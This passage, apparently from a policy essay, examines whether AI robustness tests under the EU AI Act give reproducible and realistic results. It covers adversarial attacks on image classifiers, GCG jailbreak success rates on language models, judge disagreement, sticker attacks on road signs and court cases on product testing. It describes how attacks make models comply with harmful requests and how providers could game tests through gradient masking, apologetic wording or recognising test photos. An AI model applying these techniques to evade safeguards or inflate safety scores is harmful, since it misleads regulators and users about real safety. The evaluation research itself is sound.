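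Unlike a confidence interval, the range has no probability attached. If the calculations are correct, r* is certainly inside it, but could be anywhere in it. Two laboratories can report different ranges for the same photographs without contradicting each other, as long as the ranges overlap. If the limit were 50%, the mole classifier's range of 45% to 63% would not be enough to decide whether it passes, and the laboratory would have to look for more proofs or better attacks.

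For most products the range would be too wide to help. For the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, it runs from about 0 to 73%, because no verifier can prove robustness on a useful share of the photographs. The range is much narrower for the classifier with a proved accuracy of 35.49%, but a provider that wanted such a range would have to accept lower ordinary accuracy.

Programming errors can make either end of the range wrong. Talluri cites research that found bugs in three established verifiers, so a reported c can be too high. A reported r can be too low if the attack exceeds its budget. This happened in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-test, where a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. They now save the altered photographs and use a separate program to check them against the original classifier. A provider that disputes the result can repeat this check in minutes.

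### Declaring the result method-defined

If a standard defines robust accuracy by the method used to measure it, as is done for hardness, the uncertainty budget no longer includes r − r*. The mole classifier's 63% would then be correct even if a stronger attack gave 53%.

But a provider can change a classifier in ways that raise the score without making it more resistant, for example by masking its gradients. One classifier in Croce and Hein's study scored 89.48% under one version of PGD and 0.00% under another. If a standard specified the first version, 89.48% would be the correct result.

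The other way is to use the attack in the standard to generate examples for adversarial training. The classifier may then learn to resist that attack in particular. Athalye and colleagues found this in a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers had to devise a special attack for such inputs, and they used it for both training and testing. The classifier scored 80% under this attack and 30% under a stronger one. An adversarially trained classifier without the conversion scored 47% in the same study, so a buyer who compared that figure with the 80% would have chosen the weaker product.

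A standard can make both problems less likely by prescribing several different attacks, as AutoAttack does. But Zhang and colleagues' re-test shows that even AutoAttack can be wrong by 50 points, and they conclude that a standard tool is not enough without an adaptive attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured and implemented.

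No standard can specify an adaptive attack in every detail, because the attack depends on the defence. A standard could still require one alongside the reference attack. The reference attack would produce the figure that laboratories compare. The adaptive attack could lower that figure but not raise it, and would count only if the testers handed over the altered photographs. The report for the mole classifier might then state a robust accuracy of 63% under the reference attack and add that a team found nothing lower in twenty days of adaptive testing. If an authority's laboratory later got 53%, it could give the provider the hundred additional altered photographs that the classifier had got wrong, and the provider could run them through its own copy to check the result.

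## Whether two laboratories would get the same result

An authority's laboratory that finds a stronger attack can prove its result by handing over the altered photographs. But two laboratories can also get different figures when both believe they are following the same method. A laboratory can check repeatability by running its own test again, but each repeat uses the same software, photographs and reading of the standard. Checking reproducibility requires a second laboratory, because only then can the effect of those choices be measured.

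### Causes of disagreement for image classifiers

The table lists the main causes, with the size of the effect in cases described earlier. Some of these cases are extreme.

| Cause | Case | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | AutoAttack on one classifier, four random seeds | Standard deviation of 0.016 points |
| Choice of test set | Two random samples of 1,000 photographs | Up to 4.3 points in 95% of cases |
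| Resizing and software versions | ImageNet, unaltered photographs | Up to 0.16 points |
| Number format or batch size | A network that someone has sabotaged | 98 points |
| Attack settings | Two versions of PGD on one classifier | 89 points |
| Access to the model | Square Attack alone, compared with the best of the other attacks | Up to 70 points |

Random starts hardly matter for ordinary classifiers, but they matter more if the classifier itself adds noise, because each run then attacks a slightly different target. For defences that use randomness, Talluri proposes a standard procedure with at least 50 random draws.

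The figure for test sets assumes that both laboratories sample from the same population. Suppose the mole classifier has a robust accuracy of 70% on sharp photographs and 40% on blurred ones. A laboratory whose test set is 80% sharp will get 64%, and one with equal numbers of each will get 55%. Testing more photographs won't close this gap, so a standard would have to prescribe the mix.

Preprocessing includes everything that happens to a photograph before it reaches the classifier. An attack might calculate a brightness value of 107.6, but an ordinary image file can store only 107 or 108. One laboratory may test the unrounded values in the computer's memory, while another saves each altered photograph and loads it again, which rounds them. If the second laboratory saves in a lossy format such as JPEG, it may also lose part of the attack. A standard can avoid these differences by requiring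 whole-number brightness values and a lossless file format.

For an honestly trained network, rounding differences between computers should change the classification of a photograph only when it lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. They can also slightly change the steps an attack takes, but this should have about the same effect as changing the random seed.

The last two rows of the table are a bigger concern, because these differences can arise without sabotage if a standard doesn't specify the attack's settings or the laboratory's access. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on image classifiers mostly gave attackers full access to openly published models. Language models are often proprietary, so outside testers can only send requests and read the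 answers.

### Language-model settings

A chatbot has many more settings than an image classifier. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how several of these settings affect one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They ran GCG on 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any string tried during the search worked.

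| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict filter, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| The same with a popular GCG program's filter | 78% |
| The same with a filter that allows unusual characters | 73% |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| Hugging Face's chat template, strict filter, 16-bit numbers | 85% |
| No system message | 47% |

The chat template is the hidden text that separates the user's words from the model's. The filter removes strings that no user could enter. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions. Beyer and colleagues describe all six set-ups as attempts to do the test properly, so two careful laboratories could report 71% and 85% for the same model. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because GCG makes random choices and one percentage point here is a single request, but the 30-point drop without a system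 message is much too large to be explained that way.

Some mistakes are also hard to notice. Llama 2, an older model, starts each answer with a space that disappears when the computer displays the text. The GCG attack succeeded on 91% of requests when Beyer and colleagues accounted for this space and on 63% when they didn't, so the testing error made the model appear safer.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Most researchers test resistance to attack at this setting, although chatbots normally run at a higher one. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model's average score on a set of hacking tasks fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. A second model was less sensitive, probably because other settings already limited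 its choice of words. In a separate test of whether a model acts safely, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made no significant difference.

Even at a temperature of zero, the same request can produce different answers. A server usually processes several users' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. A laboratory may therefore get a different answer on a busy afternoon than at night. It can prevent this by fixing the batch size or using software that always adds in the same order, but only if it runs the model itself.

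### How many attempts count

The number of attempts can change a result more than any of these settings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The new attack had drawn 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG had drawn one. If each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is:

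1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any attack. With 50 answers per request at a high temperature, they got at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that took only one answer per request had reported 31% for the same requests and model. The two studies used different judges and probably different temperatures, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

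They conclude that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, including over the same number of attempts, and each does so accurately. A standard could satisfy the first condition by stating the number of attempts. A laboratory that only wants an average may need fewer than ten, since the uncertainty in Seah and colleagues' hacking tests levelled off after about five. But for between 49% and 57% of the tasks in one set, some of the ten attempts succeeded and others failed, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to any one task.

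Small samples can also make two laboratories' results differ. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 requests. If the true success rate is 50% and two laboratories each draw 40 requests at random, their measured rates would be expected to differ by up to 22 percentage points in 95% of cases.

### Who judges success

A computer can score the mole classifier just by comparing its output with the correct label, but a chatbot's answers need a human or AI judge, and judges disagree.

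Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judge models assess 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. One judge was generally stricter, but the gap between the two varied by up to 25 percentage points between attacks and up to 24 between models, so a laboratory could apply no single correction for it.

Whether software or people judge the answers can change which product looks safer. In a published comparison of two commercial models on 313 harmful requests, automated judging put one model almost 9 points ahead, a statistically significant lead. When people checked the answers, the models scored 92% and 90%, and Beyer and colleagues calculate that a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

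Two judges can also be equally accurate overall and still give different results. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give a harmful answer half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. Suppose that for system A the judge recognises 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For system B the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are then:

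A: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%

B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

System B appears 14 points worse, although both are equally safe. A laboratory can calculate the true figure if it knows the judge's two error rates for each system, but it needs answers that people have already labelled to estimate those rates.

Writing style can also influence a judge model. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two sources by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently less affected. Combining several judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A provider could therefore improve its score by making its chatbot apologise more.

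In Seah and colleagues' tests, one judge model's verdicts differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%, depending on the language. But the people also disagreed among themselves, so human judges aren't a perfect reference either. For example, they differed on whether an AI assistant may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A standard would have to settle such cases in advance. It would also have to specify the version of any judge model, because Schwinn and colleagues warn that proprietary judges may change over time. If a judge changed, a laboratory could fail to reproduce even its own result.

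### The joint testing exercises

The closest thing AI has to an interlaboratory comparison is a set of three joint exercises published by a network of government AI institutes. The network has ten members, including the EU.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had its American, British and Singaporean members test the open model Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks that measured ability, not resistance to attack. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. All three members had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

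The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the text and in how long they let the model reason. After they made corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%. The standard deviation of the three results fell from 3.4 points to 0.9, although the model had not changed.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The American team, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, scored 82.7 ± 0.3, compared with 73.3 ± 0.4 for the British team and 77.5 for the Singaporean team. The American and British scores differ by more than nine points, although each has a margin of less than half a point. Each margin covers the uncertainty within one team's procedure but not the effect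 of choosing a different procedure.

The second exercise is closer to adversarial robustness. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models in ten languages. The prompts included 251 attempts to override a model's instructions or trick it into a harmful answer. Singapore ran all the tests. Japan repeated the Japanese ones and Australia the Mandarin Chinese ones, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This checks reproducibility, but two laboratories per repeated language are too few to estimate reliably how much results vary between laboratories. The attacks were also fixed texts, so the laboratories didn't have to search for new ones against each model.

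The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then divided up the settings they wanted to vary.

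This exercise also exposed faults in the test environment. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In a test of resistance to attack, such faults could make a product look safer than it is, because an attack stopped by a technical fault counts as unsuccessful.

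None of the three exercises was a full interlaboratory comparison of adversarial robustness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published under the network's new name, doesn't provide a method for one either, because it covers automated tests of ability and excludes adversarial testing. It does give useful advice on comparability, which is that evaluators should always score answers in the same way but may adapt their prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. Designers of a conformity test have a similar choice between a reference attack and an adaptive one.

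### An invented trial with five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories receive the same mole classifier, photographs and written method, and each runs the attack three times. The figures in this example are invented.

| Laboratory | Robust accuracy in three runs (%) | Average | Variance within the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.6, 63.0, 63.4 | 63.0 | 0.16 |
| B | 61.8, 62.0, 62.2 | 62.0 | 0.04 |
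| C | 63.7, 64.0, 64.3 | 64.0 | 0.09 |
| D | 62.5, 63.0, 63.5 | 63.0 | 0.25 |
| E | 57.6, 58.0, 58.4 | 58.0 | 0.16 |

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Under ISO 5725, the repeatability variance is the average of the last column:

s_r² = (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16) ÷ 5 = 0.14

The five averages have a variance of 5.5. A small part of this comes from the scatter within laboratories, because averages of three runs would differ slightly even if all the laboratories worked identically. Subtracting that part leaves the variance between laboratories:

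s_L² = 5.5 − 0.14 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.45

The reproducibility standard deviation combines both:

s_R = √(0.14 + 5.45) ≈ 2.4 points

Multiplying each standard deviation by 2.8 gives the usual limits. Two runs in one laboratory should differ by no more than about 1 point, and single runs in two laboratories by no more than about 6.6. If the legal limit were 60%, the classifier would pass in four laboratories and fail in the fifth, Laboratory E. That laboratory's three runs agree closely, so it would have no reason to doubt its result.

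Suppose E then discovers that it resized the photographs incorrectly. The mistake also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs, so comparing those figures first would have revealed it. E repeats the test and gets results 5 points higher. The reproducibility standard deviation falls to about 0.8 points and the limit for two laboratories to about 2.2. The laboratories should correct a result like this only if they find the cause, since E might have been the only one to run the attack properly.

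Five laboratories are too few to estimate the spread between laboratories precisely. If laboratories' averages follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2.3 points from five of them is compatible with a true value from about 1.4 to 6.7 points. Even perfect agreement would show only that the laboratories apply the method consistently, since they could all be using an attack that is too weak.

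For language models, the calculation would also have to separate the effects of the requests, the attempts and the judges. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for NIST, the American standards institute, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can do this by dividing the variation in the results among its sources. They also estimate how difficult each test item is. Seah and colleagues applied a similar model to the hacking tests. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most, while changing the agents' instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. NIST's report on its ARIA pilot, which tried out a broader way of evaluating AI, lists methods for capturing measurement uncertainty and carrying it through to the final score as still in development.

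### What a real trial would need

A trial would need reference models whose behaviour is well understood. One could be an undefended classifier, whose accuracy any working attack should reduce to almost 0%. Another could have masked gradients, to test which laboratories notice the masking. A third could have a robustness proof for most of the test photographs, which would reveal an error by any laboratory that reports a robust accuracy below the proved accuracy. Each laboratory should also confirm that it received an identical file.

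The reference data would be photographs with agreed labels, in a format that preserves every brightness value. For language models, the organisers would also need stored answers that people have labelled. All the laboratories could judge the same answers, which would separate disagreement between judges from differences in the attack. In the third joint exercise, the Australian, Japanese and Korean institutes did something similar when they checked Singapore's labels for the English answers.

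Fixed code would include the attack, its settings, every software version, the number format and the batch size. But if all the laboratories run the same program, they will also share its errors. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used programs often fail to filter out attack strings that no user could enter, so five laboratories using one of them might agree closely on a wrong figure.

The organisers could therefore hold two rounds. In the first, every laboratory runs the same code, so any differences come from hardware or handling. In the second, each laboratory writes its own program from the text of the standard. If the standard deviation between laboratories is 0.1 points in the first round and 5 in the second, the text leaves out something important.

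For image classifiers, computing time wouldn't be an obstacle. Five laboratories doing three 12-hour AutoAttack runs each would need 180 hours in total. Testing language models takes more computation. At its default settings, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times for each request, or 25.6 million times for 100 requests.

A trial on language models should also use open models, so that every laboratory tests the same version. Schwinn and colleagues recommend open models for similar reasons, and suggest testing one type of harm at a time to make the definition of success clearer. A program that ranks job applicants might be easier to start with than a chatbot, because the laboratories wouldn't need a judge.

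## Whether the test measures what the law protects

Five laboratories could agree on the mole classifier's robust accuracy, yet the figure might have little to do with anyone's safety. As Nolte and colleagues point out, the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A patient is harmed only if someone carries out an attack and the wrong answer affects the treatment. A fixed attack on stored photographs is easy to repeat partly because it leaves out cameras, lighting, doctors and attackers who use other methods. EU courts have reached opposite results in similar conflicts between repeatable and realistic tests, in cases about vacuum cleaners and cigarettes.

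### Vacuum cleaners with empty containers

In May 2013 the Commission adopted an energy-label regulation that required laboratories to test vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that this favoured bagged ones, whose performance drops as the bag fills. The directive behind the label refers to energy consumption "during use", when the container fills with dust.

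The Commission replied that only tests with an empty container gave comparable results in different laboratories. Dyson pointed to a method in the European standard EN 60312-1 that loads the container with dust, and submitted a report from an accredited laboratory that considered the method reproducible. The Commission objected that Dyson hadn't shown that several laboratories had tested the same model in a joint programme. In November 2015 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed Dyson's action because it still doubted that the loaded test was reproducible.

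The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* (2017) overturned that decision. The General Court had misstated Dyson's evidence and rejected it without explaining why. The Court of Justice also ruled that "during use" was an essential element of the directive, which the Commission had no power to disregard. The Commission therefore had to choose a test "as close as possible to actual conditions of use", with dust in the container, that still gave scientifically valid results.

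The case then went back to the General Court of the European Union, which held in *Dyson v Commission* (2018) that a lawful test had to be both realistic and scientifically valid. Testing with an empty container was unrealistic, so the court annulled the whole regulation without deciding whether the loaded test was reproducible. It added that if no valid loaded test existed, the Commission could have proposed changing the directive. Dyson later claimed €176.1 million in damages and lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024), the Commission's breach was not serious enough to justify damages, because the rule was difficult to interpret and the technical problems were complex.

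The case suggests that a robustness test can't use an unrealistic method, even a reproducible one, if the law requires realistic conditions. This would matter most if the Commission itself prescribed a reference attack in the substitute specifications that the AI Act allows it to adopt. But Article 15 doesn't contain the words "during use". The closest equivalents are probably the Act's definition of performance, which refers to a system's intended purpose, and the "relevant circumstances" in paragraph 5. Nolte and colleagues interpret these as known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. A court could derive a duty of realism from such wording, but with less textual support than the judges had in Dyson's case.

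Nor does the case make realism sufficient. A dust-loaded test that gave a different result in every laboratory would also have been unlawful.

### Cigarettes with covered holes

EU Directive 2014/40 limits the smoke from a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, and names the ISO standards that laboratories must use to measure them. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, from the Dutch anti-smoking site TabakNee, explains that cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke during the test, but smokers cover the holes with their fingers and lips. An alternative method, "Canadian Intense", tapes the holes shut and takes puffs more like a smoker's. With such a method, the Dutch public health institute RIVM measured emissions about three times higher on average, according to TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court*.

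The holes improve the test result without giving the user the protection it suggests, much as gradient masking does in a classifier.

In 2018 a Dutch foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, and 14 other applicants asked the national product safety authority to enforce the emission limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to that court's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the judges upheld the directive's reference to the ISO methods and found that it left no room for another method. They didn't take the studies of higher emissions into account because these were more recent than the directive.

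However, the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, so the judges held that the standards bound manufacturers with access to them, but not the general public. The Rotterdam court then sided with the foundation and found that the ISO method took too little account of blocked filters. On appeal, the case returned to the Court of Justice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation did have access to the standards, so it could not use another method to get cigarettes withdrawn. Changing the method is now up to the EU's legislators and the Commission, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026).

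The outcomes differed because legislators had required realistic test conditions for vacuum cleaners and the Commission ignored that requirement, whereas legislators had chosen the cigarette test method themselves.

Article 15 names no method, so a reference attack in a harmonised standard would have a weaker legal position than the cigarette test. A provider that passed would be presumed to conform, but an authority could try to rebut that presumption with a more realistic attack. Article 82 also lets authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. But the cigarette case suggests that if legislators wrote a particular attack into the Act, critics would have to get the law changed before they could rely on a better one.

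The 2026 judgment also requires free access to the ISO standards named in the directive. If courts apply the same rule to AI standards, this could help researchers or patient groups repeat an official robustness test. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as confirming the current approach and said it leaves copyright protection untouched.

### What attackers actually do

A reference attack such as AutoAttack gives the tester the classifier's parameters and allows a tiny change to every pixel. Real attackers may never work this way. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is by researchers at universities and at companies including Meta and Norton. They concluded from what they saw in practice that actual attackers use simple tactics. Their case material included 100 phishing pages labelled "evasive" and a 2021 contest in evading phishing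 detectors.

Later work on other systems supports the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines programs that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't normally see such a program's parameters or send it queries, and they can't change one property of the traffic without affecting others. The paper considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model the most practical attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same for gain.

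Even attacks that need only the model's answers may work less well outside the laboratory. Papers on such attacks report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds the attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the research.

This evidence doesn't show that gradient-based tests are useless. Successful attackers rarely publish their methods, and a victim may not notice the attack. The early evidence also predates today's AI coding agents, which reduce the skill needed to write an attack program.

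A gradient-based test can also stand in for a slower attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would use much the same strategy as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but would try random changes and keep the best. If so, the gradient mainly saves time, and a laboratory can do in a few days what a criminal could do in a few months. But this argument works only if the criminal makes the same kind of change as the laboratory. It doesn't cover someone who puts a sticker next to a mole or sends a photograph of a different patient.

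### Stickers on road signs

Traffic-sign recognition is a good case for comparing research results with real products, because researchers can print a pattern, stick it on a sign and drive past. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions, but a result from one car doesn't show how common the weakness is.

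Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading brands in the United States in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They designed stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using publicly available sign-recognition models because the manufacturers don't disclose their own. They first checked that they could reproduce the published attacks. Their version of one attack succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with the reported 63.5%.

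In the next tests, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Although the average doesn't show it, some attacks worked every time against certain functions of commercial systems, including one attack with a reported success rate below 20%. The published success rates were too high for most of the combinations and far too low for at least one. A regulator assesses one product at a time, so the maker of a vulnerable car couldn't defend it by pointing out that most other cars resisted the attack.

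Wang and colleagues identified one likely reason for the many failures. Once these systems detect a sign, they remember it until the car has passed it. A sticker that hides the sign must therefore work at every moment when the system could detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time, independently at each. The chance that the system never sees the sign is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

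The same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because one detection is enough. If a fake fools the model only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks that hide signs, with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% against the model alone, succeed at most 6.6% of the time against the full system, even when the attacker knows the model's parameters. The actual differences may be smaller, because real camera frames resemble each other and the successes therefore aren't independent. A laboratory that tested only the model would overestimate the danger of hidden signs and underestimate the danger of false ones.

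### Protection against one attack and not another

Preparing a classifier for faint grain may not protect it against stickers, and may even make them more effective. For example, the weighted-sum version of the mole classifier has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 or −0.01, and grain of 8/255 can lower its score by 0.96. Suppose the provider replaces it with a classifier that uses only 100 inputs, all in one small area, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The same grain can now lower the score by only 8/255 × 0.1 × 100, or about 0.31.

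An attacker can instead put a sticker over 100 inputs, which is about 33 pixels. If their values start in the middle of the range from 0 to 1, the sticker can move each by 0.5. The largest drops are then:

| Classifier | Faint grain | Sticker over 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 0.31 | 5 |

For a photograph that scores 0.9, grain defeats only the original classifier and a sticker defeats only the replacement. A fixed test with grain would reward the provider for the change, and so would a robustness proof for the same budget, because neither covers stickers.

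Real neural networks are more complicated, so protection against one kind of change may partly carry over to another. A laboratory can find out only by testing changes that the provider didn't prepare for. For the mole classifier, these might include stickers, coloured light, blur and a tilted camera. If the standard listed them all, providers would prepare for each one, so a test body might keep part of the list secret or change it regularly. Two laboratories could still use the same secret list and compare their results.

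A pixel attack may also stop working when the altered image is captured by a camera. Hammel, in conference slides from 2024, describes such attacks as very sensitive to camera noise, angle and lighting. This hardly matters if strangers can upload files to the mole classifier. But if every photograph comes from the clinic's camera, an attacker has to change something in front of the lens, and robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure resistance to that kind of attack.

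### From the model to the whole system

The parts around a model can stop an attack, but it is risky to test each part separately and multiply the results. Suppose the attack on the mole classifier succeeds for 43% of photographs. A filter rejects half of all altered files, and a doctor who looks at the rest notices 80% of the suspicious moles that the program missed. If these protections work independently, the attack succeeds against the whole system in:

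0.43 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 4.3% of cases

An attacker who can test files against the filter will send only those that pass. If this makes the filter useless, the rate doubles to 8.6%. If the clinic's doctor looks only at photographs that the program calls "suspicious", nobody checks the altered ones it calls "harmless", and the rate is back at 43%. To discover this, a laboratory would have to follow an altered photograph through the clinic's actual procedure, because measuring how well the doctor reads photographs wouldn't reveal it.

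Such a test is harder to repeat. Doctors differ, and each knows that a test is under way. For a car, the result can depend on the weather, the speed and how well the laboratory printed the sticker. But a standard can control many of these conditions by specifying the printer, the size and position of the sticker, the brightness of the light and a set of speeds. It could also require the laboratory to record the camera's footage, so that another laboratory could play it to the same system and check whether the output is the same.

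The recording would help to explain why two laboratories disagree. If both get the same result from the recording but different results on the road, the difference lies in the physical set-up. If their results already differ on the recording, the software or its settings are the more likely cause. The recording can't replace the road test entirely, because a car that brakes for a false sign changes what its camera sees next.

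### A test that only has to rank products correctly

Supporters of a fixed attack can reply that a test doesn't have to be realistic. It may be enough if products that do better in the laboratory also do better against real attackers. If every cigarette released three times as much tar in use as in the test, a regulator could keep the convenient method and divide the limit by three.

The cigarette and vacuum-cleaner disputes show how a test can fail to measure what the law protects. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that RIVM measured up to 26 times the official norm for tar when the filter holes were covered. The average increase was about threefold, so the gap probably varies between brands, and no single correction would work. Dyson's complaint was also largely about ranking, because dust affected bagged and bagless cleaners differently. The BBC's *Sir James Dyson wins vacuum cleaners appeal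 at European Court* mentions ratings of "D" or even "E".

For AI, someone would have to test the same group of products under a reference attack and in a realistic trial, where a team tries to fool the complete system, and then compare the rankings. The table gives invented results for six classifiers tested both ways.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy under the reference attack | Attempts resisted in the realistic trial |
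|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 20% |
| C | 9% | 10% |
| D | 58% | 80% |
| E | 63% | 70% |
| F | 67% | 60% |

Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure of how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of products and d is the difference between a product's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. This apparent moderate agreement comes entirely from the gap between the three weak classifiers and the three strong ones. The reference attack reverses the correct order of D, E and F. A limit of 50% would still remove the weakest products, but a buyer who chose F over D because of F's higher score would get the less secure system.

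A useful comparison would therefore need many products of the same type, including several near the proposed limit. It would also need attacks that the reference test's designers hadn't chosen, since two similar tests will naturally agree. Wang and colleagues give a reason to test complete systems. They found that one improvement to an attack seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to its success rate against a model, but only about one point once they accounted for the system's memory.

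Ranking alone also can't justify a particular limit. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the best classifier is safe enough or whether the worst is acceptable for a low-risk use. Justifying a limit would require knowing how often products with a given score fail in the realistic trial and how much harm those failures cause.

The comparison would have to continue after the test became compulsory, because providers would then have a reason to design products to pass it, as some carmakers did with emission tests. Reports of serious incidents, which the AI Act requires from providers, could help show whether products with higher scores fail less often in use. But a clinic that misses a suspicious mole may never learn that someone altered the photograph, so regulators would probably need planned trials as well.

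## Setting a pass mark and keeping it valid

Even if a test ranks products correctly, any pass mark will produce some wrong verdicts. Users bear the risk of false acceptance, and providers bear the risk of false rejection. When EU regulators moved car emission tests from the laboratory to the road, they had to choose between these risks, and at first mostly protected manufacturers.

### How diesel cars passed the test

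Under the Euro 6 standard, a new diesel car may emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. Authorities used to check the limit only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times the limit on the road. It attributes this mainly to a laboratory test that didn't represent normal driving and to some manufacturers' use of defeat devices, which reduce exhaust cleaning outside test conditions.

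Volkswagen's device is the best-known example. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021* (Bobek, 2021) describes how it recognised a laboratory test, activated the emission controls and switched them off again on the road. American authorities accused the company of using the device in September 2015. A provider could cheat similarly on a robustness test that uses published photographs by adding software that recognises them and returns stored answers.

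A working group had been developing a road test since January 2011. In the test, a car drives through ordinary traffic for about two hours carrying a portable emissions analyser. The Commission added this test to the approval procedure in 2016, alongside the laboratory test. It then had to decide how much a car could emit on the road and still pass.

### Measurement error and time to adapt

The European Commission multiplied the legal limit by a "conformity factor". The first factor, 2.1, allowed 168 milligrams on the road from September 2017. The second, 1.5, was to allow 120 milligrams from January 2020. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), the two steps were meant to let manufacturers adapt gradually, and the second was to require full compliance with the limit, with a margin for the portable equipment's additional measurement uncertainty.

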